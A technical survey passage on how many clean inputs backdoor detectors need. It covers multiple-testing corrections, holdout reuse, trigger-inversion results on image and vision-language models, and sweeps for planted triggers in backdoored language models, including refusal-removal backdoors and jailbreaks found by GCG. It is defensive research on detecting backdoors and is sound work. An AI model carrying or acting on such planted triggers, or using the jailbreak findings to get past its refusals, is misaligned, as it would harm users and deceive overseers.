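The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound. If each of m harmless candidates has a false-alarm probability of α₁, then

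P(at least one false alarm) ≤ m · α₁.

To keep the left side below α, the defender tests each candidate at the level α/m, which is the Bonferroni correction. With 24,000 candidates and α = 5%, the level is about 2 in a million. At a 20% baseline and 24 inputs, this raises the cut-off from 9 successes to 16.

The corrected rule still detects strong triggers. A trigger that works 90% of the time reaches the cut-off of 16 out of 24 inputs in all but 0.03% of batches. The rule misses partial triggers much more often. A fragment that works half the time reaches the cut-off in only 8% of batches. With 150 inputs, the corrected cut-off is 55, or 37%, and the same fragment reaches it almost every time.

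The union bound holds however the candidates' results are related. It is nearly exact for independent candidates, where the true chance of any false alarm is 4.9% and the bound is 5%. It is loosest when the candidates' results are strongly positively correlated, as in the extreme case above.

The correction takes surprisingly few extra inputs. For a single harmless candidate, the false-alarm probability is at most e^(−nD), where D is the exponent from the test of one candidate. With m candidates the defender needs m · e^(−nD) ≤ α, and taking logarithms gives

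n ≥ [ln m + ln(1/α)] / D.

The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm. With a 20% baseline and a cut-off at half, D is 0.223, so ten times as many candidates need about 10 more inputs. The same argument extends Hoeffding's inequality to m measured rates at once:

n ≥ ln(2m/α) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 10 points, ten times as many candidates need 115 more inputs.

| Candidates | Inputs to keep every harmless one below half | Inputs to measure every rate within 10 points |
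|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 185 |
| 100 | 35 | 415 |
| 24,000 | 59 | 689 |
| 1 million | 76 | 876 |
| Every three-token string (3.4 × 10¹⁵) | 174 | 1,973 |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. No one could run all the strings in that row, but if someone could, 174 independent inputs would be enough to keep a harmless string from reaching a measured rate of 50% by luck. Statistics are therefore not the main obstacle to a larger search. However, the table assumes that every harmless string has a true rate of 20% or less, which is often false.

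### Allowing a few false alarms

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a looser target, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of harmless candidates among those that the defender flags. Their procedure sorts the candidates by p-value, from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k · q/m,

where q is the tolerated share. The defender then flags the first k candidates.

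When only one candidate works, k is usually 1 and the limit equals Bonferroni's, q/m. The procedure helps when many candidates work, as can happen if a backdoor also responds to fragments and close variants of its trigger. Suppose 200 of the 24,000 candidates work 70% of the time and the rest 20% of the time. On 24 inputs, Bonferroni's cut-off of 16 successes catches about 145 of the 200 and almost never flags a harmless string. With q = 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off is typically 13, which catches about 194 and adds about five false alarms.

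The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in a particular positive way. A version that holds for any relationship divides the limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 10.7 for m = 24,000 candidates. A defender who plans to retest everything on new inputs can accept a few false alarms, but if a single flagged candidate is enough to reject the model, Bonferroni is better.

### Patterns that fit the batch

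Both corrections assume that the defender fixed the list of candidates before looking at the results. Trigger inversion has no such list, because the program keeps adjusting a pattern until it works on the batch.

Small batches make this easy. Suppose a program tries a million patterns, each of which fools a clean classifier on 5% of images. On a batch of three images, about 125 of the patterns will fool the classifier every time. On five images the expected number is 0.3, and on ten it is about one ten-millionth. Real programs follow the model's gradients (the directions in which small changes raise the score fastest), so they find such patterns far more efficiently than by trying patterns at random.

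*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a backdoor detector for image classifiers. For each pair of classes, the detector searches for a small square patch that makes the classifier assign images of one class to the other. It measures the share of images on which the patch works, averages that share over several patch sizes, and flags the classifier if any pair's average exceeds a threshold. Xiang and colleagues warn that using too few images can cause false alarms, because a patch that works on a small group of images is much easier to find than one that works on a large group.

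The detector's rates are inflated because it measures each patch on the same images used to make it, then picks the highest rate among 90 class pairs for a ten-class model. The rate is still useful because the same inflation affects clean classifiers. A defender can run the search on known clean classifiers with the same number of images and set the threshold above their results. The threshold should probably be higher when images are scarce, because having fewer images raises the rates of clean classifiers. Xiang and colleagues suggest lowering it, which would flag more clean classifiers.

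The union bound could in principle cover every pattern the search might find. A patch of 7 by 7 pixels has 147 colour values, each with 256 levels, so there are 256¹⁴⁷ possible patches. Measuring all their success rates to within 10 points would take about 41,000 images by Hoeffding's formula. This worst-case figure is far above what detectors need in practice, but it shows how many more possible candidates a pixel search has than a search over short strings. For three-token strings, the 174 inputs in the table protect against lucky results however the search picks its candidates.

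### Held-out inputs

Held-out inputs solve the problem for both kinds of search, because rates measured on them are unbiased and the usual confidence intervals apply. If several finalists reach this stage, the defender only has to correct for their number. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from their loops' reported gains. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, the ordinary sampling error for a set that size.

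The difficulty is finding the extra inputs. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that fresh data is usually costly, so analysts split the data they have. A defender who needs general prompts can often write more, but images of a particular class may be much harder to get.

Splitting 24 inputs into a search half and a held-out half of 12 each makes the search noisier. If 24,000 harmless candidates each have a true rate of 20%, the highest typically scores 75% on the search half but averages 20% on the held-out half. The final estimate is also less precise. A perfect score on 12 held-out inputs has a lower Wilson limit of 76%, compared with 86% for 24 inputs.

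For a fixed list, a defender can do about as well without splitting:

| Rule for 24,000 candidates | Chance of any false alarm | Chance of missing a 90% trigger |
|---|---|---|
| At least 16 of 24 | 2.2% | 0.03% |
| At least 8 of 12 on each half | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Both rules work well here. Using the whole batch misses fewer triggers, while splitting it also gives an unbiased estimate of the attack success rate. The comparison doesn't apply to trigger inversion, because there is no number of candidates to correct for and held-out inputs are the only simple remedy.

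Confirming results on separate inputs does not always lead to better choices. In Hu and Tang's experiments, one rule picked a version on half of the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this rule did no better than keeping the version with the highest score. Splitting the inputs corrects the estimate, but each half then has fewer inputs, which makes it harder to tell a good candidate from a bad one.

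### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

Held-out inputs lose their value if the defender keeps using them to choose between strings, because they then become part of the search. Suppose a defender tests a string on 24 held-out prompts, dislikes the result, changes a word and tests again on the same prompts. After 100 harmless variants, each with a true rate of 20%, the highest measured rate is typically 10/24, or 42%.

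*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* points to competitions on the website Kaggle, where teams can submit models many times and adjust them based on their scores on a fixed test set. The organizers also have a test set that they use only once, and comparing scores on the two sets often shows significant overfitting to the reused one.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain the damage by counting the possible sequences of answers. Suppose a defender learns only whether each candidate passes or fails, and uses the answers to design the next candidate. After k answers there are 2^k possible sequences, each of which could lead to a different next candidate. By the union bound, the chance of a misleading result for that candidate can be up to 2^k times what it would be on fresh inputs. In Hoeffding's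 formula with a margin of 10 points, each answer therefore adds ln 2/(2 × 0.1²), or about 35, to the number of inputs required. That number grows in proportion to the number of answers, whereas for a list fixed in advance it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Reusing the same prompts makes their results less reliable, and this happens faster when each test reports an exact count instead of only pass or fail. A score on 24 prompts has 25 possible values, so one score can give as much information as four or five yes-or-no answers.

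The bound is much better if one answer is rare. Suppose the defender asks 100 times whether the held-out rate is well below the rate in the search, and stops after the second yes. At most 5,051 sequences of answers are possible instead of 2¹⁰⁰, and the allowance for reuse shrinks from about 3,500 inputs to about 430. Dwork and colleagues call this method SparseValidate.

Their other method, Thresholdout, returns estimates of the rate instead of yes-or-no answers:

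1. The analyst submits a candidate, and the program computes its rate on both the search inputs and the held-out inputs.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a small threshold, such as one percentage point, plus some random noise, the program returns the rate from the search inputs. The analyst learns only that the rate holds up.
3. Otherwise, the program returns the held-out rate with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
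4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any single data point can influence an output. It lets the number of questions grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats the limit on overfitted candidates as a weakness and proposes a method that returns only yes-or-no answers. The limit is especially restrictive for trigger inversion on a small batch, where most patterns may be overfitted and would quickly reach it.

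Thresholdout's formal guarantee has no practical use for a defender with a few dozen inputs. Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out inputs for 100 questions, a margin of 10 points and a 5% chance of failure, even with the smallest budget. Hoeffding's formula requires 415 inputs per question, or 41,500 in total, if every question gets a fresh set. The theorem covers the worst case, and the method may work with far fewer inputs. Still, the sensible course for a small batch is to set some inputs aside and use them once, at the end.

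### ToxScreen's sweep of 24,000 tokens

Hughes and colleagues tested this ranking on language models with known backdoors. For each model, they drew about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted every candidate into about 150 held-out prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. They counted the trigger as recovered if its success rate was clearly higher than those of the other tokens.

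The sweep covered 28 combinations of model, attack objective and trigger type. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. Two of those 14 involved models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The trigger worked on 97% of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and 87% in OLMo-3-7B.

In other cases the ranking was much less informative:

- On Llama-3.1-8B, the median token that nobody had planted still got past the model's refusals on 53% of prompts.
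- Qwen3-4B, trained to label harmful prompts as safe when it saw the trigger, did the same for 97% of random tokens. The trigger ranked first, but Hughes and colleagues consider that meaningless.
- In OLMo-3-7B with the same kind of backdoor, the trigger came 23rd.
- In Qwen3-4B trained to stop refusing, it came 345th.

The benchmark's abstract overstates the result when it claims that the sweep recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. In two cases, other tokens scored as high as the trigger or higher on a safety label. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract from the same project, more cautiously concludes that no technique reliably finds the backdoors and that the search is likely to turn up jailbreaks instead.

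Chance explains only some of these results. With 150 prompts, the standard error at 53% is 4.1 points, so chance could lift the best of 24,000 such tokens to about 70%, but not to 97%. A strong trigger in Llama-3.1-8B can therefore still come first.

The 345th place is harder to interpret. In Hughes and colleagues' separate results, the strongest refusal backdoor in Qwen3-4B worked on only 22% of prompts, and the model complied with 13% without a trigger. If those rates held in the sweep and the other tokens had no effect, the trigger would rank below 345th by chance about a quarter of the time. Ten times as many prompts would then probably put it first. Hughes and colleagues instead suggest that other tokens truly worked better than the trigger. If so, more prompts would not help.

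If a trigger with a true rate of 55% and a rival with a true rate of 60% are tested on independent sets of inputs, the trigger measures higher about 36% of the time with 24 inputs each, 19% with 150 and 0.3% with 1,500. Larger samples make the ranking more accurate, so the rival is more likely to rank above the trigger. A Bonferroni correction and held-out inputs can't remove this rival either, because its high rate is real.

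The Qwen3-4B safety backdoor also shows a weakness in the usual baseline, which is the model's rate on unaltered prompts. With the strongest version of that backdoor, the model mislabelled only 1% of unaltered harmful prompts. If the model in the sweep had a similarly low rate, it had probably learned to react to almost any extra token, and nearly every token would look like a trigger against that baseline. A defender can check for this by inserting a few dozen random tokens at the same position and using their rates as a second baseline.

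Methods that optimize a string have the same difficulty. Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based searches, including GCG, which changes a short suffix token by token to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the searches recovered a planted trigger. They found general-purpose jailbreaks instead, and a jailbreak that works on new prompts would pass a held-out test.

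In sentiment classifiers, ordinary words can also outrank the real trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, planted the phrase "Tell me seriously." in five small models that classify film reviews. Their search used 50 clean reviews per class. It first removed about 3,000 tokens that strongly suggested a positive review to the original model, then penalized others that resembled positive reviews. Even so, the trigger word "seriously" ranked between second and fifth in every model, behind words such as "relief", "honest" and "thankfully". Searching for longer combinations helped. In the two models for which the paper lists three-token results, the full phrase "Tell me seriously" ranked first in one and second in the other.

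High scores across all candidates can be useful evidence for a defender who only has to accept or reject the model. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model is suspicious if random tokens can easily jailbreak it. Such a model may be unfit for use even if nobody planted a backdoor, though comparing it with a clean model of the same kind would strengthen the case for tampering.

### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

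Hughes and colleagues also tried to tell planted triggers from jailbreaks by looking inside the model. Their starting point is a number B that measures how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusal. They then ask how a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on B. The answer is a large table of second derivatives, and its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strength of the connection. For a candidate c they compute

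ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

A low ratio means the candidate has largely disconnected refusal from the weights that normally produce it. The idea is that a planted trigger does this, while an ordinary jailbreak lowers the refusal signal but leaves the connection mostly intact. For the sentiment backdoors, the method uses a sentiment direction instead of the refusal direction.

The filter keeps candidates that work on at least 30% of prompts and have a ratio of 0.80 or less. According to Hughes and colleagues, this removes most of the false candidates and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. The evidence for this is thin because they give no counts, and their plot averages the planted triggers from different attacks into one point per model size, which could hide a trigger that failed the filter. The cut-off for the ratio is also 0.70 in their description of the method but 0.80 in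 the plot. If they picked 0.80 after seeing the results, the filter has the same problem as a trigger fitted to its batch and needs a test on new models.

A low ratio doesn't always identify the exact trigger. In a model with a backdoor for phrases about Joe Biden, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated the backdoor on up to 97% of prompts and had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. Finding those names would expose the backdoor, but blocking only them would leave the planted phrases working. In Hughes and colleagues' post about the project, a scan that combined the curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while GCG and a variant of it never did. Like most ways of finding candidates, the filter also needs the model's weights.

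A defender can also use the model's weights to shorten the list of candidates before testing any of them. Khilar's ranking of tokens uses no prompts, so the validation batch is still unused when the defender tests the top candidates. To check that the method wasn't just picking out any unusual phrase, Khilar also trained the models on decoys, which shared some of the trigger's wording but left the answers honest. A decoy at the top of the ranking counted as a failure.

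A shorter list of candidates makes weak triggers much easier to detect. With 24 fresh inputs and a 20% baseline, the Bonferroni cut-off is 11 successes for five candidates and 16 for 24,000. A fragment that works half the time reaches the lower cut-off in 73% of batches, but the higher one in only 8%.

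## Experiments that vary the number of clean inputs

Researchers run the same detector with different numbers of clean inputs to find out how well a search can reconstruct a trigger from a small batch, which the formulas for sampling error can't predict. Some measure the ASR of the recovered trigger, and others record whether the detector flags the model as backdoored. These results can differ, because a poorly recovered trigger may still be enough to reveal a backdoor.

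### Recovering a trigger from 100, 500 or 1,000 images

Jindal and colleagues tested their search on ten backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, each adapted to a different dataset. The attack, BadCLIP, uses a faint pattern covering the whole image as its trigger, which worked on at least 90% of test images in every model. The search used 100, 500 or 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to the model's task. It went through them once, adjusting its pattern after each group of 32. A separate experiment used 1,000 images in groups of 64. The table gives the ASR of the recovered pattern.

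| Dataset | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | 1,000 in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adjustments to the pattern* | *about 4* | *about 16* | *about 32* | *about 16* |
| ImageNet (general) | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| OxfordPets | 96% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 92% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 92% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Food101 | 73% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
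| Caltech101 (objects) | 58% | 86.4% | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| FGVC (aircraft) | 58% | 83.4% | 94.3% | 89.2% |
| Flowers102 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DTD (textures) | 11% | 73.6% | 80.4% | 87.4% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 1% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 18.7% |
| **Mean** | **60%** | **89%** | **95%** | **88.5%** |

With 100 images, the mean success rate of 60% is a poor guide to any one model. Four of the ten recovered patterns worked more than 90% of the time, and three worked 15% of the time or less. The strength of the planted trigger doesn't explain the spread, since the Flowers102 model's trigger worked on every test image. The ten results have a standard deviation of 38 points, which gives the mean a standard error of 12 points. Going from 500 to 1,000 images raises the mean by about 6 points, and half of that gain comes from UCF101.

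Jindal and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images. They say in their discussion that using only 100 lowers the ASR by 50–60%, but the mean in their table falls by 35 points.

The experiment also changes the number of adjustments along with the number of images, because fewer images mean fewer adjustments. The last column suggests that the adjustments matter a lot. With about 16 adjustments, the search did no better on 1,000 images (88.5%) than on 500 (89%), and on UCF101 it did much worse. This comparison isn't perfect because the group size differs too. The experiment has no such control for 100 images. Going through the same 100 images eight times would give the search its usual 32 adjustments and show how much of the loss comes from having too few images.

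The kind of image also matters. With 1,000 images from the model's own task instead of unrelated ones, the mean rose from 95.3% to 98.6%, and the UCF101 result rose from 83.7% to 99%. A defender who can't find more images may therefore benefit from using images closer to the model's task.

Jindal and colleagues report these figures but not how often the detector flagged a model when it had 100 or 500 images. The detector flags a model when one class stands out from the others in both its ASR and how easily the search succeeded. In another of their experiments, which trained models to ignore near-copies of the trigger, the verdict followed the ASR only loosely. The pattern recovered from the DTD model worked only 32% of the time, but the model's anomaly score was 6.9, well above the cut-off of 2. The pattern from the EuroSAT model worked 68% of the time, but the model scored 1.7 and passed.

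In that experiment they also discounted the detection for UCF101 because the recovered pattern worked on fewer than half of the images, but they did not discount the one for DTD. A detector that required an ASR of at least 50% would miss three of the ten backdoors in the table when given 100 images and none when given 500.

### Averaging a score over images

In *EntropyScan*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that varying the sample size between 100 and 1,000 images had almost no effect. Their detector checks models that answer questions about pictures, without searching for a trigger. It runs the suspect model and the official clean version on the same ordinary images, then compares how the first layer of the language model in each spreads its attention over the parts of each picture.

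If p_j is the share of the attention that goes to part j, the measure of spread is

H = 1 − Σ p_j².

H is 0 when all the attention goes to one part and 0.75 when four parts share it equally. For each image, the detector calculates how far H is from the clean model's typical value. The final score, an AUC, is the probability that a random image deviates more in the suspect model than a random image does in the clean one. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and the detector flags a model at 0.8 or above.

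| Measure | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for ShadowCast | 0.868 | 0.889 | 0.871 | 0.884 |
| Score for ImgTrojan | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Score for VL-Trojan | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Time | 2.6 s | 5.0 s | 11.2 s | 23.6 s |

ShadowCast and ImgTrojan are attacks on the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, and VL-Trojan is an attack on Otter-3B. The scores hardly change, while the time rises about ninefold. Ge and colleagues chose 200 images.

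The number of images may still matter for a model close to the cut-off. The published scores appear to be averages over several models, and an average can stay the same while individual verdicts change. Suppose a backdoored model would score 0.82 with unlimited images. A standard approximation that treats the two models' results as independent gives its measured score a standard error of about 0.03 with 100 images and 0.009 with 1,000. The measured score would then fall below the 0.8 cut-off in about a quarter of tests with 100 images and 2% of tests with 1,000.

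When Ge and colleagues varied the amount of poisoned data in the ShadowCast attack, the score ranged from 0.77 for backdoors that worked 16% of the time to 1.00 for those that worked about 95% of the time. A flat curve for strong backdoors is therefore little evidence that the curve would be flat for weak ones. The table also leaves out clean models, so it can't show whether false alarms become more common with fewer images.

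### Ten images per class, or two

Older detectors for image classifiers worked with far fewer images. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020), a companion to the patch detector described earlier, examined classifiers that sort small colour photographs into ten classes. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, the detector looks for the smallest pixel change that moves at least 80% of the images from the first class to the second. A backdoor should make this change unusually small for one pair, so the detector flags the classifier if the smallest of the 90 changes is a statistical outlier at the 5% level.

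The detector was tested on 25 backdoored classifiers with 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 images per class. The trigger, a slight change to four pixels, made the classifiers mistake cars for trucks. With 10 images per class, the detector found the backdoor and correctly identified its source and target classes in over 80% of cases. Its accuracy levelled off above 25 images per class.

Accuracy probably falls on small batches because harmless pairs of classes begin to resemble the planted pair in how large a change is needed to move images from one class to the other. For a harmless pair, a single change that moves a hundred car images to the wrong class usually has to be large, while one that moves only five can be smaller. The planted trigger works on nearly all cars, so the size of the change needed for its pair depends much less on the number of images.

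The curve includes no clean classifiers, so it cannot show false alarms. In the main experiment, which used 100 images per class, the detector raised no false alarms on 25 clean classifiers, but that result may not hold with five images per class.

A later paper, *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022), uses this difference between one image and many to detect backdoors in classifiers with only two classes, which have too few class pairs for an outlier test. For each image, the detector finds a very small change that moves it to the other class, then applies the same change to the other images from its original class. The change rarely moves those images in a clean classifier but often does in a backdoored one, because the search there tends to find something close to the trigger.

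The detector averages the share of other images that each change moves, and flags the class if this average T exceeds ½. The cut-off follows from a short calculation. Take two random images, and let M be the probability that each one's change works on the other, and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, with probability 1 − M − N, only one of the two changes works, and by symmetry it is equally likely to be either. So

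T = M + (1 − M − N)/2 = ½ + (M − N)/2.

T is above ½ exactly when mutual success is more common than mutual failure. The defender doesn't need reference classifiers to set the cut-off.

With 20 clean images per class, the detector caught all 45 backdoored classifiers in one group and raised no false alarms on 45 clean ones. Xiang and colleagues then repeated the test with 2, 5, 10 and 15 images per class. Accuracy was still fairly good with five. With two, the detector caught about 80% of the attacks and raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of clean classifiers.

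The estimate of T requires at least two images. With two, each image's change can be tested only on the other image, so the estimate can only be 0, ½ or 1. The detector then flags the class only if both changes work, giving an estimate of 1. Twenty images provide 380 such trials, though they are far from independent.

The number of images per class can understate a test's sample size. For a classifier with 100 classes, the same paper used one image per class, but the detector pooled the images from all classes except the suspected target, so each estimate used 99 images.

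### Reconstructing a trigger from a single image

*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) uses only one clean image. The method makes 40 copies of it, adds different random noise to each and averages the classifier's predictions. It then adjusts the image in 400 steps to raise the average score for the attacker's class. The resulting change to the image is the recovered trigger, and Sun and Kolter measure success by its ASR on other images.

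They compared it with Neural Cleanse, an older method that looks for a small patch, and with a plain search without the noise. Each figure for a recovered trigger is an average over ten starting images.

| Planted trigger | ASR of planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | Plain search | With noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon on the main object | 100% | 12% | 36% | 88% |
| Square of 30 × 30 pixels | 54% | 16% | 54% | 88% |
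| Nine pixels | 99% | 0% | 84% | 99.5% |
| One pixel | 80% | 0% | 85% | 99.5% |

Some recovered triggers worked better than the planted ones, but they were also allowed to be stronger. Changing the single pixel moves an image by a distance of about 1, while the search could move it by 5 or 10.

Several experimental choices favour the method. Sun and Kolter assumed that the defender knows the target class, and they tried eight settings on each image and reported the best result. They found that only the true target class gave a high ASR in these four backdoored classifiers, but they tested no clean classifiers and left detection for later work.

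The starting image also mattered. For the nine-pixel trigger, two photographs with busy backgrounds in the trigger's corner gave triggers that worked 82% and 75% of the time, while a plain white image and a plain black one both gave 100%. A search can therefore start without a real photograph, but a defender still needs a batch of real images to measure the ASR of the trigger it finds.

### Why some methods need more inputs

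For a detector that averages a score, the number of inputs depends on how clearly backdoored models differ from clean ones. Let d be the difference between their average scores and s the standard deviation from one input to the next. With n independent inputs, the average has a standard error of s/√n. If the cut-off lies halfway between the two, and the errors follow a normal curve, the chance of a wrong verdict is the area of the curve beyond

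d√n/(2s)

standard errors.

| Difference between models | Inputs for 6.7% errors | Inputs for 0.13% errors |
|---|---|---|
| d = 3s | 1 | 4 |
| d = s | 9 | 36 |
| d = 0.3s | 100 | 400 |

A hundred images are more than enough when the difference is large, as it is for ImgTrojan and VL-Trojan in Ge and colleagues' table.

A search has to find a pattern before it can measure the pattern's ASR. Jindal and colleagues' pattern covers an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, about 150,000 values. Each adjustment to it follows a direction averaged over one group of images, and this direction is noisy when the group is small. When they used the same 1,000 images one at a time, the search made about 1,000 adjustments instead of 32, yet the mean ASR fell from 95% to 76%. A search is also more likely to fit a small batch by accident than a large one.

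Using more images can steady the search's direction, but Sun and Kolter got a similar effect from 40 noisy copies of one image. Their search also makes 400 adjustments, a hundred times as many as Jindal and colleagues' search makes on 100 images. The number of inputs a method needs therefore doesn't depend only on whether it searches or averages. A search with many adjustments and a steady direction can succeed on very little data, at least against the triggers in these experiments.

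### Prompts for language models

A scanner for language models can need several prompts even if it never searches for the trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) reconstructs the attacker's target response token by token, using the model's probabilities averaged over a set of clean prompts. It uses 20 prompts by default and reached an average AUC of 0.98 in tests on 153 models.

Shen and colleagues warn that averages over a limited number of prompts are imprecise, so the correct next token may no longer rank first. One such error can make the rest of the reconstruction go wrong. In a made-up example, the correct token's probability exceeds that of the next-highest token by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts.

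| Prompts | Standard error of the lead | Chance of losing first place at one step | Chance of losing it at least once in six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 13% | 57% |
| 20 | 0.09 | 1.3% | 7% |
| 80 | 0.04 | under 0.001% | under 0.01% |

The last column assumes the six steps are independent, which is not quite true because they all use the same prompts. To make up for having few prompts, Shen and colleagues keep several of the top tokens at each step instead of only the first. A correct token ranked third then survives, but the scanner has more work to do.

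### How few models lie behind each curve

A batch of 1,000 images can give a precise ASR for one model and still be of little use for predicting another model's ASR. General claims about batch size therefore depend as much on the number of models tested as on the number of images.

| Experiment | What it measured | Backdoored models at each size | Clean models at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jindal and colleagues | ASR of recovered trigger | 10 | 0 |
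| Ge and colleagues | Detection score | Not given | Not given |
| Xiang and colleagues, ten classes | Verdict | 25 | 0 |
| Xiang and colleagues, two classes | Verdict | 45 | 45 |
| Sun and Kolter (one size only) | ASR of recovered trigger | 4 | 0 |

Jindal and colleagues used only one model for each of ten datasets. Their paper also reports both 94.7% and 98.2% for what seems to be the same test, BadCLIP on Caltech101 with 1,000 images. Differences of three or four points between sample sizes may therefore be noise.

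For the ten-class detector, "over 80%" means at least 21 of 25 classifiers. The 95% Wilson interval for 21 of 25 is 65% to 94%. With 100 images per class, the detector caught 23 of the 25, which gives an interval of 75% to 98%. Using the same classifiers at every sample size makes the comparison more precise than these intervals suggest, but a gain of two classifiers is still too small to establish a difference.

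The two-class experiment is the most informative because it counts both misses and false alarms. If the detector caught 36 of 45 attacks with two images per class, the interval for its detection rate is 66% to 89%. If it raised four false alarms on 45 clean classifiers, the interval for its false alarm rate is 3% to 21%. Both intervals are probably too narrow because the 45 tasks share classes. They are all the possible pairs of ten classes, so each class appears in nine tasks.

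Settling such differences would take a larger experiment. Suppose using more images raises a detector's true detection rate from 80% to 92% and never turns a detection into a miss. Researchers would then need 65 backdoored models for an 80% chance of showing the improvement with McNemar's exact test at the two-sided 5% level.

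## What a scan costs and what wrong verdicts cost

Testing one candidate trigger on a few dozen clean inputs takes little compute, but when a scan covers thousands of candidates, each added input means thousands more runs.

### The bill

For one model and one unwanted behaviour,

runs = candidates × inputs × outputs per input.

A defender who scans several models, or looks for several behaviours with different prompts, multiplies this again. The full cost is

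cost = runs × (tokens per run × price per token + cost of judging one output) + cost of collecting the clean inputs.

Hughes and colleagues tested 24,000 candidates on about 150 prompts each, which took about 3.6 million runs for one model and one behaviour. Their 28 combinations of model and behaviour took about 100 million runs, and sweeping each of the roughly 800 models in the benchmark once would take about 2.9 billion. The baseline adds only 150 runs per model.

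Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to their list, but an outside defender can't do that and so needs a longer list. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,257 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include an unknown one-token trigger only 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts takes 19.2 million runs.

Converting runs into hours requires knowing how many tokens the model writes per second. Hughes and colleagues used one A40 graphics processor for models of up to about 13 billion parameters and one or two of the faster A100s for larger ones, but they don't report how long the sweeps took. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar scan, which tried about 41,000 tokens on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, took 12 to 17 minutes on one A100. If each token was tried on one document and the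 average summary had 100 tokens, the model wrote 4,000 to 5,700 tokens per second. The table assumes 5,000 tokens per second.

| Tokens written per run | 24,000 candidates | Whole Llama 3 vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (Microsoft's limit for the fixed sentence) | 6 A100-hours | 34 A100-hours |
| 100 (a short answer) | 20 | 107 |
| 512 (Microsoft's limit for code) | 102 | 547 |

These figures could be several times too high or too low. More documents per token would make the sweep faster and cheaper, up to a limit. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations per second in the usual 16-bit format, and each token takes about two operations per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model can't exceed about 19,500 tokens per second. At that speed, the 20-hour sweep would still take about 5 hours. The table also leaves out the time spent reading prompts, which makes up most of the total when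 the answer is a single word such as "safe".

Judging responses with a text match costs almost nothing, but using a judge model can cost as much as running the model being tested, because the judge has to read every response. Hughes and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, to measure the headline success rates for the backdoor triggered by discussion of a public figure. They considered separate calls to it for every candidate "prohibitively expensive", so they used Llama-3-8B for the sweep. This was sensible, but the two judges may have different error rates, so a token's rate in the sweep can't be compared directly with the headline rate.

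The clean inputs can be the most expensive item if people write them by hand. Suppose a prompt takes five minutes to write and check, labor costs $40 an hour, and an A100 rents for $2 an hour. Then 150 prompts cost $500, while the 20-hour sweep costs $40. But the same prompts can be used for many models, and spread over 100 models they cost $5 per model.

### Longer triggers

A trigger of several tokens multiplies the bill, even with a search that skips nearly all combinations. Li and colleagues study backdoors that make a model write far longer summaries than the user asked for, so that the user pays for the extra tokens. With the trigger "Tell me seriously", summaries of legal cases were about seven times as long as without it. Their search for the trigger builds it up one token at a time:

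1. Score every English token in the vocabulary by how much it lengthens the summaries, with a penalty for words that openly ask for length, such as "Expanded".
2. Keep the ten best.
3. Add every token to each of the ten, in every possible position, and keep the ten best results.
4. Repeat until another token improves the score by less than 10%.

Let T be the time for one scan of the vocabulary. When the search builds strings of length j, the new token can go in j places in each of the N strings it has kept, which takes N × j scans. Reaching length J therefore costs

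T × [1 + N × (2 + 3 + … + J)].

With N = 10, a two-token search takes 1 + 20 = 21 scans and a three-token search takes 1 + 20 + 30 = 51. Trying every combination would take 41,000 scans for two tokens and 1.7 billion for three.

The figure of 51 is low for a defender who doesn't know the trigger's length. The search stops only after trying a fourth token and finding little improvement. By the same formula, that round adds 40 scans, for a total of 91.

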